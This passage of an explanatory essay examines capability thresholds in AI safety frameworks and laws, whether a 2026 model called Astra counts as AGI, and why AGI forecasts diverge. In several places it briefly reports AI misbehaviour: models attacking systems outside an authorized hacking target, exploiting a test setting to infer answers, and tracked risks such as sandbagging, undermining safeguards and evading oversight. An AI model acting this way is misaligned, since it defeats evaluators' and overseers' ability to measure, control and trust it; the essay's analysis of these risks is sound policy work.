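An incident that killed 500 people could therefore be a catastrophe in California but fall short of severe harm in OpenAI's framework, which requires thousands of victims. A thousand unconnected incidents that killed one person each would not count as a catastrophe in California. Legislators could have chosen other numbers, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of an earlier draft gives the threshold as 100 deaths.

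New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that bring it closer to California's law.

The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment backed by about 30 countries, also uses the term "general-purpose AI", while the US government has adopted the grander "Super Intelligence". "Significant generality" is as vague as anything in the definitions of AGI, but it is a low threshold that every leading chatbot easily meets, so regulators will seldom have to argue about borderline cases. Arguments about AGI, by contrast, concern the systems that companies are now releasing.

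### Vague words in the thresholds

Critics can fairly object that "meaningful", "sufficient" and "many" are not much clearer than "general". OpenAI's Critical level requires a model to break "many" hardened systems. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes expert-led tests in which Astra took over a computer through a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. It is a matter of judgment whether success against two targets shows that a model can break "many". Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

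Numerical thresholds help, but they also need interpretation. OpenAI gave Astra four tests related to the High level in biology. Astra passed two when only correct answers were counted. On a third test, with 60 questions and a pass mark of 80 percent, it scored 63 percent but refused to answer many questions. OpenAI counted every refusal as a success, which raised the score to 90 percent, because refusing doesn't show that a model lacks the knowledge. The company is considering retiring two of the tests Astra passed because recent models do so well on them that the results may no longer be informative.

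Tests can also go wrong in ways that no definition would prevent. In a test that OpenAI has now retired, a model had to pick out which of five proteins would bind to a target. The testers did not tell it that only one protein in each group would bind. Some versions of the model worked this out from a setting in the test software whose name included "single_true".

The vagueness does less damage if the burden of proof is on the developer. OpenAI tightened security when it could not "rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level, weeks before it concluded that Astra had. Under a rule like this, developers apply safeguards in unclear cases, and people can argue about the exact boundary afterward.

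Some thresholds could be more precise. OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement includes making a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that for several months. Google DeepMind's lower threshold for AI research only requires progress to be "substantially accelerating from historical rates". OpenAI's High level for self-improvement is also less exact than its Critical level. It uses a "mid-career research engineer" as the benchmark, but AI already writes much of the code at leading companies, and it is unclear how much more it would have to do to equal one. There has been a similar dispute over Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

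### Companies can move the line

The companies that have to obey these thresholds also write them. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had four risk levels and included persuasion. The 2025 version has two levels and leaves out persuasion because it doesn't fit the company's criteria for severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz finds that reasoning unconvincing. He accepts that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion but thinks OpenAI should still track it. He also misses the lower levels, which had helped him compare models that were not yet dangerous.

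OpenAI also allows itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce the change, conclude that it did not meaningfully increase overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor. Google DeepMind also considers whether other companies' models are equally capable and less protected. This reasoning is sound for a single release, since withholding a model does little good if people can get the same help elsewhere. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one influences the others' standards.

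Astra's release shows how much discretion OpenAI still has. The 2025 framework calls for halting development at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. In August the company paused some work and continued other work under stricter controls. On September 1 it announced in a single post that Astra was at the Critical level and that the safeguards were good enough for release. Whether OpenAI should have stopped all work on August 7 depends on whether being unable to rule out a threshold counts as reaching it. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, still described the update as future work.

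Written thresholds at least leave a record. Mowshowitz could compare two versions and criticize what was missing. He could not have done this if OpenAI had quietly changed what it meant by AGI. Revisions can also make a framework stricter, as when Google DeepMind added lower thresholds in April 2026 for harm that is significant but not severe. Frontier Risk welcomed this change in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, but noted that the framework still depends on internal judgment, with little outside accountability. Laws could set the thresholds, but California's law mostly lets developers set their own, which they must publish.

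### Compute as a stand-in for danger

Training compute can be measured exactly but is only loosely related to danger. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that advances in reasoning can unlock new abilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm". The software change behind Astra's jump on ARC-AGI-3 added nothing to its training compute. A small model trained only on biological data might be dangerous and still fall far below either legal threshold.

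A fixed compute threshold also misses more models of a given capability as training methods improve. Suppose developers need only a third as much computation each year to build an equally capable model. Matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2025 would then take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2027, which is far below California's threshold and only just above the EU's.

The best argument for using compute as a threshold is that developers know roughly how much they will use before training begins, when there is no model to test. Both laws use compute mainly to decide which developers have extra duties, and leave it to later assessments to determine whether a model is dangerous. Including a harmless model creates some extra paperwork, but missing a dangerous one could be far worse. This favors setting a low threshold and letting regulators add models below it, as the Commission can.

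### Dangers that are not on the list

A list of thresholds covers only the dangers that its writers thought of and knew how to measure. OpenAI acknowledges this in its criteria, which include a second list of abilities that it is still studying, such as acting for long periods without human direction, deliberately doing badly on tests, undermining safeguards, and surviving and replicating without help. These are closer to general abilities than to weapons skills, and they could make every item on the main list more dangerous. OpenAI warns, for example, that a model skilled at both hacking and long independent work could bypass the systems that the company uses to track all other risks.

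Jurkovic's scenario in which leaders gradually hand too many decisions to machines would also be hard to fit into the main list. Nobody has a good test for it, and much of the harm would be slow. It depends on AI being competent at many ordinary tasks, none of which would trigger a threshold by itself.

Developers can add thresholds to their lists, as Google DeepMind has done. One of its new thresholds applies when a model understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out its "significantly undermining human control". That threshold doesn't depend on any particular weapon or type of attack. Regulators could also use a broad measure of ability to decide which models need a close look, and specific thresholds to decide which safeguards those models need. The EU already does something like this. Its rules apply to models based on their generality,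 and developers must then assess specific risks. The broad measure wouldn't need a score that counts as AGI, but it would have to rise when a model becomes more capable in ways nobody had listed.

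## Has AGI arrived? One model judged by several definitions

OpenAI could place Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity without deciding whether it was an AGI. The company's president and the head of Nvidia, which supplied the chips, both gave opinions on whether it was, but neither explained what would count as an AGI. Astra meets some of the many definitions other people have proposed and fails others.

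### The announcements

"For me personally, I do think we're there," OpenAI President Greg Brockman told reporters when the company released Astra on September 3, 2026, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. He left users to decide whether the model met their own definition of AGI. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement, he said he thought OpenAI would "cross most people's AGI threshold" with the previous model, Astra or the next one. This is a prediction about people's opinions, so it could come true even if no two people had the same threshold.

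Huang wrote "AGI has arrived" on X three days later. It was his third such announcement, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026). In March he had used a definition from the podcast host Lex Fridman, under which AGI is an AI that could start a technology business and grow it until it was worth $1 billion. Huang said AI had already achieved this, and added that the company wouldn't have to stay that valuable (Fortune, 2026). His September post didn't mention the $1 billion test. According to TechSpot, he had also said on an earnings call that AGI was a senseless milestone.

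OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes him complaining of "no evidence and no definitions" and of "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". The AGI Society tried to address this on September 10 by comparing Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the years, though it found none that was generally accepted. The Society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models for two of the tests, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by creating something its designers can't explain.

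### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 provides some of the best evidence about Astra because it includes a comparison with people. It consists of small, unfamiliar turn-based games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles, played the games first. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the players who finished it.

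Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need much more exploration than people even after it learned to finish the games. Astra also kept notes in a compact code of its own, recording where objects were and how they interacted. Marcus has argued for years that AI needs explicit models of the world, like those in Astra's notes. In a post that gleem quotes in *On Progress Toward AGI*, he called the result "extraordinarily vindicating" and accepted that Astra looked like a genuine advance.

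ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire "any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Astra met that standard in these games, but ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and goals, unlike most of life. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the test covers only one part of intelligence, and said he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

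Counting actions also leaves out everything Astra learned before its first move. Joscha Bach, who took up AGI when it was unfashionable, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the whole internet. Bach imagines a system that is more compact than a person, has read far less and still learns better. No large language model comes close to that, however few moves it needs in a game. But a well-educated adult would also fail this test, because it requires learning better than people do from far less reading.

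### Why the same model scored 62.7 and 99.9 percent

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that a model works inside software called a harness, which controls what tools it can use and what it remembers from one request to the next. A game in ARC-AGI-3 takes many requests. In ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carries over only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

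ARC Prize ran both harnesses with different amounts of reasoning. The runs that preserved Astra's reasoning also cost less, about $17,000 to $23,000 each, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 for the standard runs.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
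| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Even Astra's lowest score with preserved reasoning was 34 points above its best standard result. Astra therefore probably lost most of the points it missed in the standard harness because it forgot what it had worked out, not because the games were too hard. OpenAI had noticed the same problem in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and condensing the conversation tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. But the harness doesn't explain all of Astra's progress, because GPT-5.6 had scored below 10 percent in July and Astra's 62.7 percent was already a large improvement.

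Both scores are valid. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The other harness is closer to how people took the test, since they kept their memory between moves. ARC Prize also tried a third harness in which Astra could write and run code, and Astra built a maze solver. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, because the human players had no such tools.

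### A model, a product or a company

"Astra is an AGI" could therefore be a claim about a model alone or about a model with a harness and tools. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, notes that people also rely on notebooks, calculators and one another, and sees no obvious reason to take an AI's tools away before judging it. That seems right if the question is what the product can do, but then the people it is compared with should have their tools too.

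Some claims that AGI has arrived are about all of a company's systems rather than one model. Within days of Astra's release, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society points out that an internal model more capable than Astra found the proof, while Astra helped to formalize and check it. A company's systems could together meet a definition of AGI that none of them meets alone. A government worried about OpenAI's power should consider the internal model, although a customer who wants to know what Astra can do should ignore it.

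The Society wrote before anyone had verified the proof. The proof has since held up, and AI systems proved other long-standing conjectures that autumn. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra also helped to show that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous record of 240.

These proofs show skill far beyond that of a well-educated adult, but they hardly affect some verdicts on AGI. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics on Hendrycks and colleagues' test in 2025, so solving a problem that no mathematician had solved would not add any points. The proofs matter more to people who define AGI by invention. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, considers invention the main remaining gap, and the next version of ARC Prize's test will focus on it. Bauschard also reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested training a system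 only on what people knew in 1910 to see whether it discovers general relativity. Proving an existing conjecture is a different achievement, because somebody has already asked the question and a computer can check the answer.

### Paid work

To count as AGI under OpenAI's Charter, a system must outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, a test of professional tasks, and 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam, which involves using a computer. On OSWorld 2.0, another computer-use test, it scored 72.6 percent with partial credit and took roughly 40 minutes per task. These are large improvements. On AutomationBench, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18.1 percent.

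The company's tables compare Astra with other models but give no scores for human workers, so they don't show whether a score of 41.4 percent is better or worse than a professional would get. In the same tables, Astra scored 61.2 on a broad index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7. Anyone who calls Astra an AGI because of its all-round ability should probably say the same of Claude Fable 5.1.

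Investors don't seem to expect AI to be able to take over most work soon. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that each percentage point of extra economic growth should add about a point to real interest rates. Yet Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi of MIT found that long-term US Treasury yields have on average fallen by more than a tenth of a point around major model releases. Investors could be wrong, though, about what the models can do.

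Fridman's definition is easier to check. When Huang made his September announcement, nobody could point to a billion-dollar business that an AI had built alone or with one person. The analyst Gil Luria called the idea of such a business hypothetical until someone builds one.

### Time horizons and reliability

METR measures how long a task an AI can complete, in terms of how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Testers time human experts on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and then run each AI on the same tasks. They fit a curve that can be written as

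P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where t is the human time for the task and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The AI is predicted to succeed half the time when t equals h, so h is its 50 percent time horizon. The 80 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve reaches 80 percent.

The 50 and 80 percent horizons can be far apart. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists GPT-5's as 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, using figures from METR's report. These imply a k of about 0.8, and extending the same curve gives a 99 percent horizon of only about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and small errors would matter too much. The half minute is therefore only a rough estimate, but it illustrates how a system that can do an afternoon's work may still be unreliable at small jobs.

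A 50 percent horizon is an average across tasks, and a model can be much more reliable on some than on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer could give the tasks it always fails to somebody else, but the tasks with mixed results are more trouble because somebody has to check the work every time.

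These horizons are approximate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the estimated doubling time by less than 10 percent, so the trend is more trustworthy than any one model's horizon.

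By May 2026, the best models were too capable for METR's tests to measure well. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview that month, it warned that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. By then, METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models asked to design new AI tests did not produce one that METR's staff considered useful, and that they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models have improved faster at coding partly because a computer can check the answers, which makes it easier to train them on coding tasks.

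Even the longest horizon would not meet the Charter's definition. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do any eight-hour job. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear goals, while most jobs involve other people and knowledge that workers pick up over months. The human times are also closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who knows the project.

### The ten tasks and other objections

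Marcus and Miles Brundage bet, at 10 to 1 odds, on what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, is more optimistic about AI progress than Marcus. They chose ten tasks and agreed that doing at least eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. The tasks include mastering a new video game within hours, laughing at the right moments in a film and writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay. Roytburg presents the list as a way to make "well-educated adult" concrete, and Halperin said that by this standard "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI".

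Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence, which is fair, since hardly any well-educated adults could write an Oscar-worthy screenplay. Forrester also accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, but this objection is weaker because Marcus and Brundage agreed on the list long before Astra existed. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are relevant to the video game task, though the games in that benchmark are much simpler than most commercial ones.

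Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra does nothing he couldn't do himself, though it works faster. He also thinks it lacks a creative spark. By some definitions, his first remark is close to a favorable judgment, because matching a skilled researcher is most of what "human-level" requires. But the remark could be true even if Astra couldn't do many of the things Goertzel can.

Agüera y Arcas, by contrast, thinks AGI arrived years before Astra. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he said. People can lose their language through brain damage and still play chess or compose music, but in a language model he sees no clear separation between language and reasoning. Learning to predict text therefore gave the models a very wide range of abilities that nobody had trained them for directly. On this view, Astra is a better AGI than its predecessors but not a new kind of system.

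The verdicts differ even though everyone is judging the same model.

| Definition | Does Astra meet it? |
|---|---|
| Can attempt an open-ended range of tasks (Agüera y Arcas) | Yes, and so did models released years earlier |
| Matches the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks (Level 2) | Plausibly, but nobody has agreed on the tasks |
| Acquires any human skill as efficiently as people do (ARC Prize) | In the games tested; unclear for most other skills |
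| Full marks in all ten domains (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Unclear; GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories |
| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's Charter) | Not shown |
| Builds a $1 billion company (Fridman) | Nobody had an example in September |
| Does eight of Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | No, in Halperin's judgment |
| Learns better than people from far less reading (Bach) | No |

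### Which disagreements are about facts

Chalmers's method of barring the disputed word removes several of these disagreements. Agüera y Arcas and Bach could probably agree that language models can attempt almost any request and that learning to do so took an enormous amount of text. They disagree about which of these facts should decide whether something is an AGI. Walsh doubts that Astra matches all human cognitive abilities, but Brockman never said it did. Experiments on Astra would not settle either dispute.

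The argument over learning is partly factual. Musser counts learning among the weaknesses of current models. Brockman told Stratechery that whether a system stores what it learns in the model itself or in a notepad is a detail, and that simple note-taking has worked far better than he would have expected. OpenAI now lets Astra keep notes during long coding projects and search its earlier work. Hendrycks and colleagues might call this another workaround that hides a missing ability, but people can test whether it works.

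Testers could give an AI and several new hires the same job and the same feedback for a year. Each month, everyone would get unfamiliar cases of similar difficulty. If the AI's error rate fell as quickly as the new hires', it would have learned on the job in the sense an employer cares about, regardless of where it stored what it learned. Comparing it with a second copy whose notes were erased each week would show how much of the improvement came from experience. The testers would have to freeze the underlying model, since a developer's update could look like learning.

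Reliability is easier to test, but it takes many tasks. Even if a system never fails, it needs 299 successes in a row before testers can be 95 percent confident that its success rate is above 99 percent, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5 percent. If each task would take a skilled person a week, finding and checking 299 of them is a large project. Testers should also record how often a person had to step in, because on many benchmarks a supervised success would count as a pass. When Halperin asked GPT-5.6 to move some playlists from iTunes to Spotify, it succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours.

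### Whether arrival changes the risk

The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns on the day Huang announced that AGI had arrived. People can draw either conclusion from the same model, whether or not they call it AGI. The label doesn't change the evidence about Astra's dangers either. In one of OpenAI's tests, models faced a hacking task that was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in public use, attacked something outside the authorized target 48 percent of the time, and Astra never did. That is reassuring, but less so if Astra is also better at hiding its reasoning.

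Declaring that AGI has arrived could even make people's estimates worse. Someone who had heard that AGI would be catastrophic might conclude that the warnings were wrong because the world survived September 2026. But a warning about systems that outperform nearly everyone at nearly everything barely applies to Astra if Astra is an AGI only in a weaker sense.

The facts that people argue about when they discuss arrival do affect risk, but not always in the way a definition would suggest. An employer may need an AI that succeeds 99 times out of 100. An attacker who can try again may need only one success. If each attempt has an independent 10 percent chance of working, twenty attempts give

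1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

or an 88 percent chance of at least one success, unless the failures alert the defenders first. A system could therefore be much too unreliable to count as an AGI under OpenAI's Charter and still be reliable enough to do serious damage.

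## How much disagreement about timelines comes from definitions

People who judge Astra by different definitions will also give different dates for AGI's arrival, but forecasts can be decades apart even when the definitions are almost the same. A clear example is a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in the fall of 2023 among people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 researchers took part, 15 percent of those contacted.

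### Two similar questions and a 69-year gap

In the survey, Grace and colleagues described human-level AI in two ways. They asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", which they call high-level machine intelligence. They also asked about full automation of labor, when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. For both questions, they told respondents to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury duty.

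Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reached 50 percent in 2047 for the 1,714 forecasts about tasks and in 2116 for the 774 forecasts about occupations.

This is odd, because occupations consist of tasks. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, so for any year t

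P(every occupation by t) ≥ P(every task by t)

and full automation should come at the same time or earlier, not 69 years later. The survey gave different versions of its questions to random subsets of respondents, so differing views about AI progress are unlikely to explain the gap.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers about tasks and occupations differ, but they offer several possibilities. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about occupations, people had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about surgeons may make full automation seem further away. Some respondents may also have thought of physical work only when they read "occupation",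 or answered about adoption despite the instructions.

The gap was already present in the first survey in the series, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The forecast was 2061 for tasks and about 2138, or 122 years away, for full automation.

The format of the answers also affects the estimates. Half the respondents in 2023 gave the probability of an event by fixed dates, typically 10, 20 and 50 years away. The others gave the number of years until the probability would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. Both groups read the same definition of high-level machine intelligence, but the estimated time until its probability reached 50 percent was 34 years for the first group and 17 for the second.

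*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* cites two survey forecasts, 2047 and 2116, while arguing that the confusion over AGI is more than noise, but these dates look more like evidence of noise. People who disagree only about definitions could each have a stable forecast. In this survey, however, people with similar beliefs gave incompatible answers to nearly equivalent questions. This suggests that many had no settled forecast to report, and a more exact definition would not have given them one.

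### More recent forecasts

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting geopolitical events). According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey run from April 20 to May 11, 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor. Panelists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree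 that such a system exists, and when this would happen if it did.

The median expert put the probability at 80 percent and the date at 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also said 80 percent, but put the date at 2047. People who quote only the year leave out the condition. An 80 percent chance of AGI this century and an even chance of 2050 or earlier if it comes make

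0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

or only a 40 percent chance by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50 percent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 percent, which would be around 2057. This is approximate, since it combines medians from two questions.

In most respects this AGI is easier to build than the high-level machine intelligence of 2023. It doesn't have to do physical work, it can cost more than a person, and it can fail at some tasks. The institute also asked its experts after more than two years of rapid progress. Yet their date is three years later than the 2023 one, even before adjusting for the condition. Definitions can't explain the later date. It may be later because the institute asked different people, or because it required a majority of the panel to agree, which could take time.

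Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 39 percent of US adults and 91 percent of Anthropic staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, explains that the question was about technical feasibility, not use. In August, 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff took part, though only half of the adults got questions about 2030. Adults could answer "don't know", and the researchers excluded those answers, while staff could only skip a question. When pollsters asked a new sample of adults in September, 44 percent expected AI to have this ability by 2030.

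Each question on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has written criteria for when it is settled. The criteria for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) include a requirement that someone test the system and announce it publicly. In February 2025 the median forecast was 2026. By October the estimate had moved to October 17, 2027.

A separate Metaculus question has stricter criteria. According to The Decoder, these include expertise in many fields, success on difficult intelligence tests and enough robotic skill to assemble a car from instructions. The system must also pass an adversarial Turing test, in which a person asks questions designed to expose it as a machine. Both Metaculus questions require a single unified system that can explain its actions.

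Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, reports that 76 percent of the 475 respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. This question was about a method, not about when AGI would arrive. A researcher who expected a new method to produce AGI in 2028 could have given the same answer as one who thought AGI was a century away, so the survey does not fully support Salvaggio's title. The survey also found that 77 percent would put AI with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of the direct pursuit of AGI, but that result concerns priorities, not timing.

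Since then, large language models have proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove and learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people. Anyone who doubted in 2025 that such models could do these things was wrong. It is harder to say whether the 76 percent were wrong, because developers have also changed how they train models to reason and how the surrounding software preserves that reasoning. People would disagree about whether these changes scale up the approaches of 2025 or replace them.

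The table shows how much the forecasts vary. The median for the 2023 survey is the year in which the averaged forecast reaches 50 percent.

| Event | Respondents | Date of survey | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | AI researchers | Fall 2023 | 2047 |
| Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | AI researchers | Fall 2023 | 2116 |
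| Someone announces the first "weakly general" AI system | Metaculus users | October 2025 | October 2027 |
| Most of the institute's panel agrees that AGI exists | Experts | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Same | Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI succeeds at 80 percent of software tasks that take experts eight hours | Experts | April–May 2026 | 2030 |
| Same | Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 2028 |
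| Same | US public | April–May 2026 | 2037 |
| AI can make a Nobel-level discovery | US adults | August 2026 | After 2030 |
| Same | Anthropic staff | August 2026 | 2030 or earlier |

### Events, progress and adoption

Some of this spread exists because the forecasts are about different events. The word "every" makes a particularly large difference. Suppose there are 20 occupations, and each has a 95 percent chance of being within AI's abilities by 2035. If the chances are independent, AI will almost certainly be able to do most of the occupations by then, but the chance that it can do all of them is

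0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

Two people could agree on all 20 probabilities and still give very different dates for AGI. In reality the probabilities are not independent, which makes the gap between the dates smaller.

The event being forecast can also change without anyone noticing. Salvaggio describes a conversation between the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI. They began with AI that does "basically anything a human being could do behind a computer", but at one point AGI only had to exceed human abilities "in some cases". Such changes can also go unnoticed when the same abbreviation has different definitions. In the AI Impacts surveys, HLMI stands for high-level machine intelligence and covers every task. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, it stands for human-level machine intelligence, which needs to beat the median paid worker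 at only 90 percent of economically relevant tasks.

Beliefs about progress are a large, separate source of disagreement. Anthropic's staff and the public were 52 points apart on the same question about Nobel-level discoveries, although they largely agreed about what AI could already do. Forecasts can also change a lot while the definition stays the same. The Decoder reported that the median date on the harder Metaculus question had moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 in about a year. FutureSearch found that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and earlier again in early 2026. It used one definition to compare forecasters, which it admits was "a bit of a stretch" for some of them.

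People may not realize how much they disagree. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a wide range of dates for high-level machine intelligence, but only 10 percent of those who answered a follow-up question thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher.

Timelines also depend on whether a definition of AGI is based on what AI can do or on the jobs it has replaced, because adoption can lag behind ability. *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026) describes a scenario in which AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, mostly autonomously, but its use lags behind. A forecaster who expects this scenario would give an earlier date under the ability definition than under the jobs definition.

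When the Anthropic researchers put people's answers into an economic model, the median adult's answers implied US growth of 5.4 percent in 2030, and the median employee's implied 17.1 percent. According to the Korean summary, beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to this gap. Those beliefs may reflect experience. Among people who use AI at work, 59 percent of employees and 26 percent of adults said it cut the time for a task by at least three quarters. Both groups could be right about their own work, so a better definition of AGI would not make them agree.

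None of these surveys shows what share of the overall disagreement comes from definitions. For any two people, though, it is possible to estimate the share by asking each of them about both events. Suppose that Ana and Ben, from the earlier example, now give these median dates:

| Event | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| AI matches the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks | 2029 | 2032 |
| AI outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, physical work included | 2040 | 2045 |

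Ana uses "AGI" for the weaker system and forecasts it in 2029, while Ben uses it for the stronger one and forecasts it in 2045. If Ben adopted Ana's definition, he would say 2032, and the 16-year gap between them would shrink by 13 years. If Ana adopted Ben's, she would say 2040, and the gap would shrink by 11. Definitions therefore account for between 11 and 13 years of the gap, and beliefs for the rest. The forecasting institute could make the same comparison across its panel by asking everyone to forecast dates for several events, in random order and in more than one format.

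### How to make a forecast checkable

A checkable forecast needs a probability, a deadline, and criteria that specify the test, the pass mark and who decides. Google DeepMind's "plausible by 2030" lacks a probability.

The Forecasting Research Institute has a panel decide, so no one has to test a system in every office occupation. But forecasters are then predicting what other forecasters will think, which is easy to confuse with predicting what AI will do. According to a discussion of the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its first report because of an error involving this kind of question.

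Forecasters also need milestones that come well before 2050, so that people can check their forecasts sooner. The AI Futures Project forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, which is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the original version of the project's model based this forecast on METR's time horizons, which anyone can follow.

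A milestone is informative only if forecasters commit in advance to what they will conclude from it. Let M be the milestone. Then

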